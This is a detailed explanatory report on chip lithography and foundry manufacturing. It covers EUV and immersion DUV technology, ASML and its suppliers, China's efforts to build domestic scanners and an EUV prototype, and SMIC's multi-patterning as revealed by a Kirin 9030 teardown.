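Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm. The aperture can be this large only because the light passes through a layer of water. Numerical aperture is the refractive index n multiplied by a sine, so it cannot exceed 1 in air, where n is 1. In water, n is about 1.44 at this wavelength.

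Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and have an aperture of 0.33. With k₁ at 0.4, the half-pitch is 0.4 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or 16 nm. The wavelength is 14 times shorter than in DUV, but the lines are only about 2.4 times finer because the aperture is a quarter as large and k₁ is higher. ASML's newest machines, called high-NA EUV, have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to 10 nm at the same k₁.

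A fab that needs finer lines than one exposure can print must build up the pattern in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. The table gives the minimum number of exposures if the fab simply prints interleaved sets of lines.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k₁ | Half-pitch in one exposure (nm) | Exposures for a 20 nm half-pitch | Exposures for a 10 nm half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
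| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A fab without EUV can therefore still make lines well below 40 nm, but at a higher cost. Each exposure needs its own mask and has to line up with the earlier ones. Lee quotes an analyst who expects the extra steps to cause more alignment errors, more defects and lower yields than EUV. Even a fab with EUV machines uses DUV for most layers, since only some layers of a chip have such fine lines.

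High-NA machines also have drawbacks. The depth over which the image stays sharp is proportional to λ ÷ NA², so the larger aperture cuts it by almost two-thirds, and the wafer has to be flatter. The optics also shrink the pattern eight-fold in one direction, which halves the field to 429 mm². Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 mm², so a fab would have to print it in two halves and join them almost perfectly, or the designer would have to split it into chiplets.

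A high-NA machine costs around €350 million and a standard EUV machine €160–200 million, according to the German technology news site Heise (*China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*). At those prices, two exposures on a standard machine can be a better choice than one on a high-NA machine. Intel received the first high-NA machine in late 2023, but TSMC said in 2025 that its 1.4 nm process would not need one.

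### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine uses a laser to heat tin until it emits 13.5 nm light, because the laser cannot emit that wavelength itself. A generator shoots molten tin droplets, each about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. ASML's *Light & lasers* puts the rate at 50,000 droplets per second, so they are 1.4 mm apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, the second pulse strips up to 13 electrons from a tin atom. This creates a hot, dense plasma that emits many kinds of radiation, including EUV. A curved mirror collects the light and directs it into the scanner.

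For years this source was too dim. The number of wafers a scanner can print per hour depends on how much light reaches them, and a machine this expensive has to print many. Only a few percent of the laser's energy becomes EUV light. The industry's target for mass production was 200 W of EUV light, which required a laser of more than 20 kW, according to Laser Focus World (2017).

The German company Trumpf had long sold powerful carbon dioxide lasers for cutting and welding metal, but it had to rethink its system completely for lithography. The first pulse turned out to be essential because it flattens each tin droplet into a pancake shape, which is a better target than a sphere. The laser of an early machine, the NXE:3100, had three main amplifier stages. Trumpf now uses five, which strengthen a weak pulse more than 10,000-fold and deliver over 30 kW on average, or about 0.6 joules per droplet.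 The tin would soon coat the collecting mirror if a flow of hydrogen did not carry it away.

Getting the light to the wafer is just as hard. Glass and air both absorb EUV, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and the light travels through a vacuum. Ordinary mirrors would not work either, so ASML's have over 100 layers, each of which reflects a little light and is just thick enough for the reflections to reinforce each other. Each mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections. Of 200 W from the source, about 6 W would reach the resist.

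The mirrors also have to be smooth to within less than the thickness of an atom. ASML says that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The largest mirrors in the high-NA machines are a metre across. The mask is also a layered mirror, so a flaw buried in its layers can appear in every chip printed with it.

The resist had to change as well. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains a fourteenth as many photons. They arrive at random, and when too few land on a very small spot, a contact or a piece of wire may be missing. More light per wafer reduces the problem but slows the machine, which is another reason for a brighter source. ASML plans to reach 1,000 W by firing 300,000 laser pulses per second, up from 100,000, and sees a clear path to 1,500 W, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*.

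None of these parts was of much use without the others, which helps explain why development took so long. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made with EUV light in 1986. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and began installing research machines at partners such as IMEC in Belgium in 2006. Samsung and TSMC introduced the first commercial EUV processes in 2018 and 2019. Heise reports that ASML almost ran out of money during development. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy about 23% of the company and to pay for part of its research.

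The first phones with EUV-printed processors went on sale in 2019. One of those processors was Huawei's Kirin 990 5G, which TSMC manufactured less than a year before the United States cut off Huawei's access to the foundry.

### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles the machines, but it depends on other companies for the parts that are hardest to make. Zeiss, in Germany, has supplied the optics for all of its lithography systems since the late 1980s, and Heise names Zeiss as the only supplier of some EUV mirrors. Trumpf, also in Germany, makes the laser that hits the tin. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the rest of the light source, as well as lasers for DUV machines. Its engineers had worked on EUV since the 1990s. ASML also relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, as TrendForce noted in 2025. To use the machines, chipmakers also need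 resist, most of which comes from Japan.

A competitor would have to replace this network or persuade its members to supply a second customer. It would also have to share a small market. ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, and only five companies use them widely: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. ASML planned to spend around €1.2 billion on research and development in the third quarter alone. Even a company that mastered the technology could find it hard to recover spending on that scale from half of this market.

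The United States has legal grounds to claim control over Dutch EUV machines mainly because they use an American light source, made by Cymer. The machines also grew partly out of research in US national laboratories. The claim rests on the foreign direct product rule and the limits on American content.

Washington could also take the simpler step of blocking exports of the light sources from San Diego, which would not depend on any claim over foreign goods. That would be an extreme step, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel need the same machines to make chips for American customers. The United States has instead relied largely on the Dutch government, which requires its own export licences and has not allowed EUV machines to go to China.

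The other countries in the network have similar power over its output. Germany could block Zeiss's mirrors, and ASML would have no other supplier.

### Why Nikon and Canon fell behind

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Japanese camera makers Nikon and Canon dominated lithography. Both made their own lenses. The electronics group Philips and a Dutch equipment maker founded ASML in 1984. It was a minor competitor that bought its optics from Zeiss, and it gained ground partly by making faster machines. From 2001, its scanners had two wafer stages, so they could measure one wafer while exposing another.

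Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, widened ASML's lead over Nikon and Canon. Around 2000, most of the industry expected to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm, which would have required new lens materials. Burn-Jeng Lin, an engineer at TSMC, argued that adding water under the existing lenses would achieve more. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 for 193 nm light, which reduces the effective wavelength to 134 nm, shorter than the 157 nm alternative. ASML developed its first immersion system in 2003 and worked closely with TSMC. Nikon followed with production machines a few years later, but by then many chipmakers had built their processes around ASML's. Canon never became a significant supplier of immersion machines.

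As a result, Nikon and Canon had less revenue to spend on EUV. They were also outside the American programme that developed much of the technology. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium to pay for EUV research at three US national laboratories. ASML joined in 1999, but neither Japanese company did, at a time when many in Washington still regarded Japan's chip industry as the main rival. Nikon built EUV prototypes but gave up before it had a commercial product. Canon now sells older types of scanner, along with machines that press a pattern into the resist like a stamp.

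Nikon still makes immersion scanners. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, considers them as good as ASML's but writes that Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. Each scanner distorts the image slightly differently, and a fab tunes its masks and recipes to the machines it has. If a second brand prints the next layer, the two distortions have to match to within nanometres. The engineer adds that ASML's machines generate data that even the fabs cannot see, which ASML uses to improve the next model. A supplier with few machines in use has little such data, which makes it harder to catch up.

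This is one engineer's opinion, but it fits the way fabs work. It implies that a Chinese company could build a good immersion scanner and still fail to sell it. The engineer concludes that allowing some ASML immersion machines into China keeps domestic competitors out of the market. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports a similar view from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who said in October 2026 that he sees no threat from Chinese toolmakers because they have made little progress and lack motivation.

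Neither of them is neutral, since Fouquet wants to keep selling to China and the engineer is arguing against a bill in Congress that would ban the sales. The comparison with Nikon also has a weakness, because TSMC can ignore Nikon and buy from ASML instead, whereas a Chinese fab that loses access to ASML would have to use a worse machine.

### ASML's sales and its Chinese customers

Demand for AI chips has made ASML's machines scarce. The company's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with a net profit of €4.96 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion for the whole year and growth of more than 45% in its EUV business (金融界, 2026, *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向*).

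These sums come from a small number of machines. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) reported sales of 86 new lithography systems, up from 67 in the first quarter. It can build about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, in addition to the 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to increase both figures by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring EUV output to roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML says even this planned capacity will fall short of demand in both years. Foundries and memory makers that want to produce more AI chips therefore have to wait for scanners, regardless of what their governments decide about exports.

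In the third quarter, servicing and upgrading machines already in use brought ASML €3.29 billion, 28% of its sales. ASML's engineers help install the machines and regularly maintain them, and according to Heise, a machine is not worth much without that support. A government that can stop the servicing therefore keeps some control over machines that left the Netherlands years ago.

China has been one of ASML's largest markets despite the restrictions. It accounted for 42% of sales in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% the quarter before, according to TrendForce. ASML sold 72 machines in the third quarter, including six used ones (ASML, 2025). Nine of the 72 were EUV machines and 38 were immersion machines (Fudzilla, 2025). Because none of the EUV machines could go to China, China's share of ASML's DUV sales must have been well above 42%.

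According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML attributed China's high share of its sales to a backlog of orders from before 2022, when it had "underserved" Chinese customers, and predicted that the share would fall significantly in 2026. Chinese orders now matter less to ASML because capacity is short and another customer will probably take a machine that China can't buy.

The machines already delivered to China will matter for longer than the annual sales. @lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 ASML immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion, are operating there. ASML would need almost three years to make that many at its 2026 capacity.

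## China's attempts to build its own lithography machines

Chinese fabs bought their immersion scanners from ASML because no Chinese company could supply one. China is now trying to build its own machines of both main types, immersion DUV and EUV. A domestic immersion scanner would let SMIC keep making its current chips if ASML had to stop selling to China. An EUV machine would let it print finer patterns in one exposure. Chinese fabs began testing domestic immersion scanners in 2025, but nobody has reported a working chip from a Chinese EUV machine.

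### From SMEE to Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed company, has worked on lithography since 2002. Its most advanced product in regular production is the SSA600, a 90 nm-class scanner that uses 193 nm light without water. In 2023 it announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, and state media soon deleted a report of its success. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026) found that no fab had deployed the scanner. However, SMEE said at a 2026 trade fair that its 28 nm machine was in the final stage of customer validation, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

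In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with a resolution of only 110 nm, which is a better guide to what it can build dependably. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts SMEE's share of the world market for i-line machines, an older type used for mature chips, at 4%. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a Chinese equipment executive said that one SMEE machine had been in a customer's fab for a year and still did not work properly.

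The Shanghai startup Yuliangsheng has got further. It was founded in 2022 and came out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, which denies any affiliation. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, and compared it to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Heise's *7 nanometers* explains that the scanner should be able to make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multiple exposures. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's scanners, so the new machine would reduce its dependence on ASML without letting it print finer patterns.

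In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed firm in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion scanners, and Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relies on one anonymous source, who said Aishengna had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Public records support the link to Yuliangsheng, since the two share an address, though they are still registered as separate companies. Aishengna was established in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two shareholders, both state-owned.

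Aishengna therefore probably manufactures the scanner that Yuliangsheng developed, but the reports do not fully agree. In July, Aishengna planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027. In September, the Financial Times still named Yuliangsheng as the maker and gave a target of 12 by the end of 2026. Twelve is possible, because DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. Neither company has confirmed any of this or shown a machine in public.

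Merging China's lithography teams would make sense. American Affairs describes two camps competing for money and influence in Chinese toolmaking, one led by Huawei and the other made up of traditional equipment companies. Yuliangsheng comes from the first camp and SMEE from the second. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of three other chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation.

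### Huawei's part and the missing components

Few companies can make the lenses and light source of an immersion scanner, and a fab has to risk wafers and time to test a new machine. Huawei is working on both problems. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said that "Huawei is playing a project management role in China's DUV push" (Financial Times, quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Huawei tests the scanner on its own production lines and helps suppliers get their machines into SMIC's lines. Its investment arm, Habo, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes very precise optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources for DUV machines.

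These investments have not yet replaced the foreign parts. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly contains projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry told the Financial Times that the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. This source may be enough for prototypes, but it seems unlikely to supply 20 machines a year. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for light sources. Tom's Hardware reports that many other critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries limited planned output in 2026 to about five scanners.

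A fab that switched to domestic scanners would still need foreign photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

### From a printed pattern to volume production

A scanner that prints good patterns may still be of little use to a chipmaker if it places them inaccurately on top of earlier ones (poor overlay), prints too few wafers per hour, or is often out of service. ASML's best immersion scanners print 330 wafers per hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm.

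Overlay is especially important in multi-patterning. If a fab prints 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps as two interleaved sets, and the second set lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps become 17.5 and 22.5 nm wide, which may be acceptable. SMEE's December 2025 contract specifies an overlay of 15 nm, though for a machine meant for much coarser work. An error that large would leave gaps of 5 and 35 nm, and some of the lines would probably touch. A scanner can therefore be adequate for 28 nm chips but fail at 7 nm, even though its lens is just as sharp.

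A scanner's average output is its speed multiplied by its uptime. Nobody has published these figures for Aishengna's machine, but a hypothetical new scanner that printed 150 wafers per hour and worked 60% of the time would average 90 wafers per hour. An ASML machine at full speed with 90% uptime would average almost 300, so a fab would need more than three of the new scanners to replace it. Analysts at JP Morgan made the same point about the July reports, writing that "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs are what matter".

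The tests so far suggest that the machine is at an early stage of development. TrendForce reports that fabs are trying it on relatively simple chips while engineers refine it, and that SMIC does not plan to integrate it into production lines before 2027. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC has also used it with multi-patterning for 7 nm-level chips. But Tom's Hardware expects anything below 10 nm to require a redesigned scanner and several more years. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004, a year after ASML developed its first immersion system.

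At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need more than 17 years to match the roughly 350 ASML immersion scanners now in China. A few domestic scanners could still be useful sooner, because a fab could use them for some of a chip's coarser layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones.

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

Reuters revealed the EUV project in December 2025. Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* describes a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers finished in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, then made its own many times larger to get more power. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more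 realistic.

Most of this account comes from two anonymous people. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, published a commentary attacking the story, but Asia Times notes that the commentary did not deny the laboratory's existence.

The project relies heavily on ASML's technology and former staff. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines, while a camera films each desk. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Some of the engineers who joined the project work under false names. Potkin's sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The government runs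 the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

The prototype's main weakness is its optics. A state institute in Changchun brought the EUV light into the optical system, which made the machine operational, but the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

There has been little public sign of progress since. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. In June the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody had published any evidence by late July, according to *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

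Gilli and colleagues argue that even a complete machine would help China less than one might expect. An EUV system has more than 100,000 components, or about 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems. Each has to stay within tight tolerances while nearby parts give off heat, vibration and contamination. ASML and its suppliers learned to manage this through decades of failures and repairs, and much of what they know isn't in any blueprint. A copied scanner would also need compatible equipment and materials. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop EUV resist, and two or three companies make the mask blanks. To keep its scanners running, ASML has roughly 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, each of whom trains for close to a year before working alone.

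The Shenzhen team has some of this knowledge, since it includes people who worked at ASML. But as Nikkei Asia reports, ASML's chief executive says people who worked on the light source usually don't know how the optics work. A few dozen recruits would therefore leave many gaps in the team's knowledge.

### Other ways to make EUV light

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup with roots in Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source that vaporises tin with a laser, as ASML's does. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports an output of just over 15 W and 90% domestic components. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W, or 40 times as much. Mirror losses would reduce 15 W to about 0.4 W at the resist. Langdao expects to commercialise its source in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names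 output power and long-term stability as the major challenges.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites two Korean professors who were sceptical of the announcement. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China may want to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. CSIS makes a similar argument about local governments and universities, which compete for Beijing's attention. Langdao's figures could still be right, and a company that wanted to exaggerate would probably not have admitted to only 15 W.

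Other Chinese researchers are trying different methods:

- Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, uses a solid-state laser where ASML uses a carbon dioxide one. Chinese industry already makes many solid-state lasers, and they avoid some patents. His team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of about 5.5%. For the same amount of light, the laser would have to be 1.6 times as powerful. Each pulse carries up to 0.6 joules, about as much as ASML's laser delivers to a droplet, but a production machine must repeat this 50,000 times per second.
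- Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin with a laser and adds a high-voltage discharge to form the plasma. Chinese media put its output at about 100 W. Some analysts say this design is difficult to scale up, and fabs normally use such sources to inspect masks.
- Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator. In "steady-state microbunching", electrons circle a ring in bunches so short that their light waves reinforce each other. This would do away with the tin, but the ring would be 100–150 m around, and the idea is still at the research stage.

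Gilli and colleagues think China's most rational bet is a new lithography technology, because ASML would have no head start in it. They add that none of the candidate technologies is close to replacing ASML's machines.

Xizhi, a machine from Hangzhou, draws patterns on the wafer with a beam of electrons instead of light. Its makers claim a line width of 8 nm. Because it draws each pattern point by point, it is far too slow for mass production, but it is useful for research and making masks.

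### Why etching and deposition tools are further ahead

Chinese companies have done much better with other chipmaking tools than with lithography. According to China's semiconductor industry association, domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The domestic share was over 40% for etching and thin-film deposition, 25% for measurement tools and 18% for lithography. Most of the domestic lithography equipment was for older chips and packaging.

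Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025, ahead of the American company KLA. It has only just begun to develop lithography machines. AMEC, which specialises in etching, increased its revenue and profit by more than 30% that year, and the cleaning specialist ACM Research had sales of $901 million. But Nikkei Asia found in 2025 that both SMIC and the memory maker CXMT had lost significant yield by using domestic equipment, and a Chinese executive admitted that most of it could not match the leading foreign products.

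The difference is partly technical. An etching machine treats a whole wafer at once in a chamber of reactive gas. If a new model etches slightly unevenly, engineers can change the gas, the power or the timing of that one step. A scanner has to place each pattern within nanometres of one that another machine printed weeks earlier, and engineers can only partly compensate for a poor lens. Etching and deposition also had several strong foreign suppliers, so more companies knew how to build the tools and their parts.

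Chinese fabs have also had less need for a domestic scanner because they could stock up on foreign ones. They bought €8.9 billion of equipment from ASML in 2024. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that this stockpile has given China time. The stockpile also left domestic scanner makers with few willing customers. Burn-Jeng Lin, who championed immersion lithography at TSMC, said that a newcomer needs chipmakers' support and accumulated experience as well as money.

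### Disagreement over timing

The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein considers this lack of customers decisive because it deprives a newcomer of data from working fabs. The engineer therefore rejects estimates that by 2030 China will have the immersion scanners it can't import, and thinks that time favours the United States. However, if ASML had to abandon its machines in China, Aishengna could service and study them and collect their data.

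This argument does not quite fit how Chinese fabs behave. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers give local suppliers the data and settings from their foreign machines to help them improve. Nikon never had this kind of help at TSMC. Since the end of 2025, at least half of the equipment for new fab capacity has to be domestic, so fabs have a reason to buy Chinese scanners even if ASML's are better. Lin Qingyuan of Bernstein argues that export controls push fabs to work with domestic toolmakers, which gives the toolmakers practical experience.

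The engineer is still right about the quality of the data. ASML's machines record some data that fabs can't see and so can't pass on, and a few scanners printing simple chips yield much less information than hundreds in volume production. Aishengna can probably learn while ASML keeps selling to China, but more slowly than it would as the only supplier.

Those who expect faster progress point to China's funding and to ASML's example. The third phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) and focuses on the lithography supply chain. Chinese engineers also know that EUV works commercially, which ASML did not know for most of its development. Didier Scemama of Bank of America expects China to make some progress in five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks its machines are unlikely to compete with ASML's but will be "good enough for China".

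*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses ASML's history as its reference and gives much later dates than the Chinese government's. The forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones.

| Machine | Milestone | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Start of integration into SMIC's production lines | From 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
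| Immersion DUV | Commercial-scale production of machines | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project |
| Immersion DUV | First viable scanner for 7 nm chips | By 2038 | James |
| EUV | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 (official), 2030 (insiders) | Potkin |
| EUV | Commercial light source from Langdao | 2029–2031 | Tom's Hardware |
| EUV | Viable machine | Doubtful before late 2036 | Jo |
| EUV | Commercial-scale production of machines | Late 2030s | AI Futures Project |

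The insiders' date of 2030 is not especially optimistic by ASML's standards. After building a working prototype, ASML took about five years to get machines to research partners and 17 or 18 years to reach the first commercial processes. At that pace, counting from early 2025, the Shenzhen project would reach research use in 2030 and commercial production in 2042 or 2043. Commercial production in the late 2030s would therefore be several years faster than ASML's. China could manage that because it can copy a working design and employ people who helped build it, but it would have to find a substitute for Zeiss, ASML's partner from the start.

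## Foundry manufacturing in Taiwan and in China

Until China has EUV machines, its foundries have to make their most advanced chips with immersion scanners, nearly all of which come from ASML. TSMC also used immersion scanners for its first 7 nm chips in 2018. SMIC, China's largest foundry, can now fit about as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC can with its 6 nm process, but SMIC needs more steps and loses more chips to defects.

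### What a foundry knows

To make TSMC's chips, a company would need working process recipes as well as the same machines. Each of the hundreds of steps has a recipe that sets the gases, temperature, pressure and timing, and engineers find good settings only by running many wafers. The steps also affect each other. For example, a trench etched slightly too narrow at the bottom may pass inspection, then end up with a gap in the copper when a later step fills it.

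The shape of a transistor depends heavily on such recipes. SMIC uses FinFETs, in which current flows through an upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped over it. A taller fin carries more current, and a narrower one is easier to switch off. Ahmad and Wagner describe Intel's first fins, in its 22 nm process, as short, wide and tapered, and those in its 10 nm process as taller, narrower and more vertical. If a fab makes the fins too tall and narrow, they become fragile or uneven, and transistors that should be identical behave differently.

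Large chips require extremely low defect rates. If a die has 10 billion contacts between transistors and wires, and one contact in 10 billion fails at random, the average die has one fault and only about 37% of dies have none. Engineers find such rare faults by testing huge numbers of dies and tracing the failures to a process step, a machine or a batch of material. TSMC finds these faults sooner than its competitors because it has more advanced wafers in production.

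The foundry gives customers some of this knowledge as design rules, which are part of the process design kit. A rule might set the minimum distance between the end of a wire and the next contact, because the foundry has seen failures when they were closer. If the rules are too loose, yield falls, but making them stricter than necessary wastes chip area.

Access to equipment is not enough to keep a new process on schedule. Intel could buy any machine on the market, but its 10 nm process, which also relied on quadruple patterning, did not reach volume production until 2019, about three years late.

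### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

TSMC's sales reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue came from the 2 nm process, 33% from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm. SMIC's most advanced process is in the 7 nm class, so 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue came from generations that SMIC does not yet offer. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, accounted for 68% of TSMC's total revenue.

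TSMC does not publish its share of the world's AI processors, but it is probably around 90% or higher, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all work with TSMC and Huawei's Ascends were only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that almost every AI company works with it. He also said that customers keep raising their orders and that he could not tell whether the shortage would grow or shrink.

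TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025, and the company expects 2 nm output to double in 2027. New processes are expensive at first, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin to growing 2 nm shipments, though the company still made a record profit.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made 4 nm chips since late 2024. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that the second is complete, that TSMC is installing equipment there, and that volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. TSMC is also evaluating sites in Texas. However, it plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six elsewhere, and its costs are still higher abroad. The American fabs will reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan only slowly.

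Besides TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only companies outside China that make chips at this level. Samsung has had trouble winning large customers from TSMC, but in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with it for AI chips from a new fab in Texas. Intel mostly manufactures its own processors. Its newest process, 18A, supplies power through the back of the chip, which frees the front for signal wires. Western designers can use either company as an alternative to TSMC, but neither has shown that it could make as many chips as TSMC does.

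### Double and quadruple patterning

An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure, and diffraction rules out anything below about 71 nm. SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, has fins and wires at less than half that pitch. SMIC appears to make its finest layers with self-aligned patterning, which needs only one exposure for the lines. The interleaved exposures described earlier are another way to make such fine lines, but they require the second set of lines to land precisely between the first.

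In self-aligned double patterning, the fab first prints a row of temporary bars and covers them with a thin, even film. It then etches straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the bars and the floor between them but leaves it on the bars' sides. When the fab dissolves the bars, the film from their sides remains, forming twice as many lines at half the pitch. In quadruple patterning, the fab uses these lines as the bars for a second round.

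Ahmad and Wagner inferred from the finished chip that SMIC prints bars at a pitch of 128 nm, which become lines at 64 nm and then fins at 32 nm. The fins in the processor cores were about 32 nm apart, with some wider gaps that alternated between 78 and 88 nm. Bars at two different pitches could have produced that pattern, but a single 128 nm grid explains both it and the more complicated pattern in a block of memory beside the graphics processor's logic.

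The lowest layer of wiring, which connects transistors within a small block, has a pitch of 32.5 nm. Double patterning could not produce it, because the fab would have to print bars at a 65 nm pitch, below an immersion scanner's diffraction limit. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need bars at 76 and 80 nm, which the scanner can just print. For the 76 nm pitch, the factor k₁ in the resolution formula has to be about 0.27, compared with a physical minimum of 0.25.

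The method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs extra masks to cut them into separate wires or remove the fins it doesn't want. The cuts are so small and close together that one layer may need several of these masks. Each mask adds another exposure, etch, cleaning and measurement. The extra exposures take up time on ASML scanners that SMIC cannot easily replace, so a fab with a fixed number of scanners completes fewer wafers.

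The lines align with each other automatically, but the cuts must be aligned to them. SMIC's finest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm. If the edge of a simple cut is meant to fall in the middle of a gap, it can be off by only about 5 nm before it reaches a wire. An alignment error of 2.5 nm would use half of that margin, before any other variation. Film thickness also matters because it sets the width of the lines or the gaps between them.

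Every added step also has a small chance of ruining a die. If 50 extra steps each ruined 0.2% of the dies, the fab would lose almost 10% of its output. An EUV machine can print a 32 nm pitch in a single exposure, although that is close to its practical limit.

### The Kirin 9030 teardown

In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor to examine N+3. Their laboratory mapped the blocks on the die, cut very thin slices through its logic and memory in two directions, and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. It did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, its 6 nm process.

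The analysts estimated density by measuring the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard cell, the basic building block of a layout. A cell of a given design takes up less area if either measurement is smaller, so density is inversely proportional to their product. The table's figures for N+4 and N+5 are the analysts' estimates for SMIC's next processes. The density of N+2, SMIC's previous process, follows from its dimensions if SMIC's other space-saving techniques were the same.

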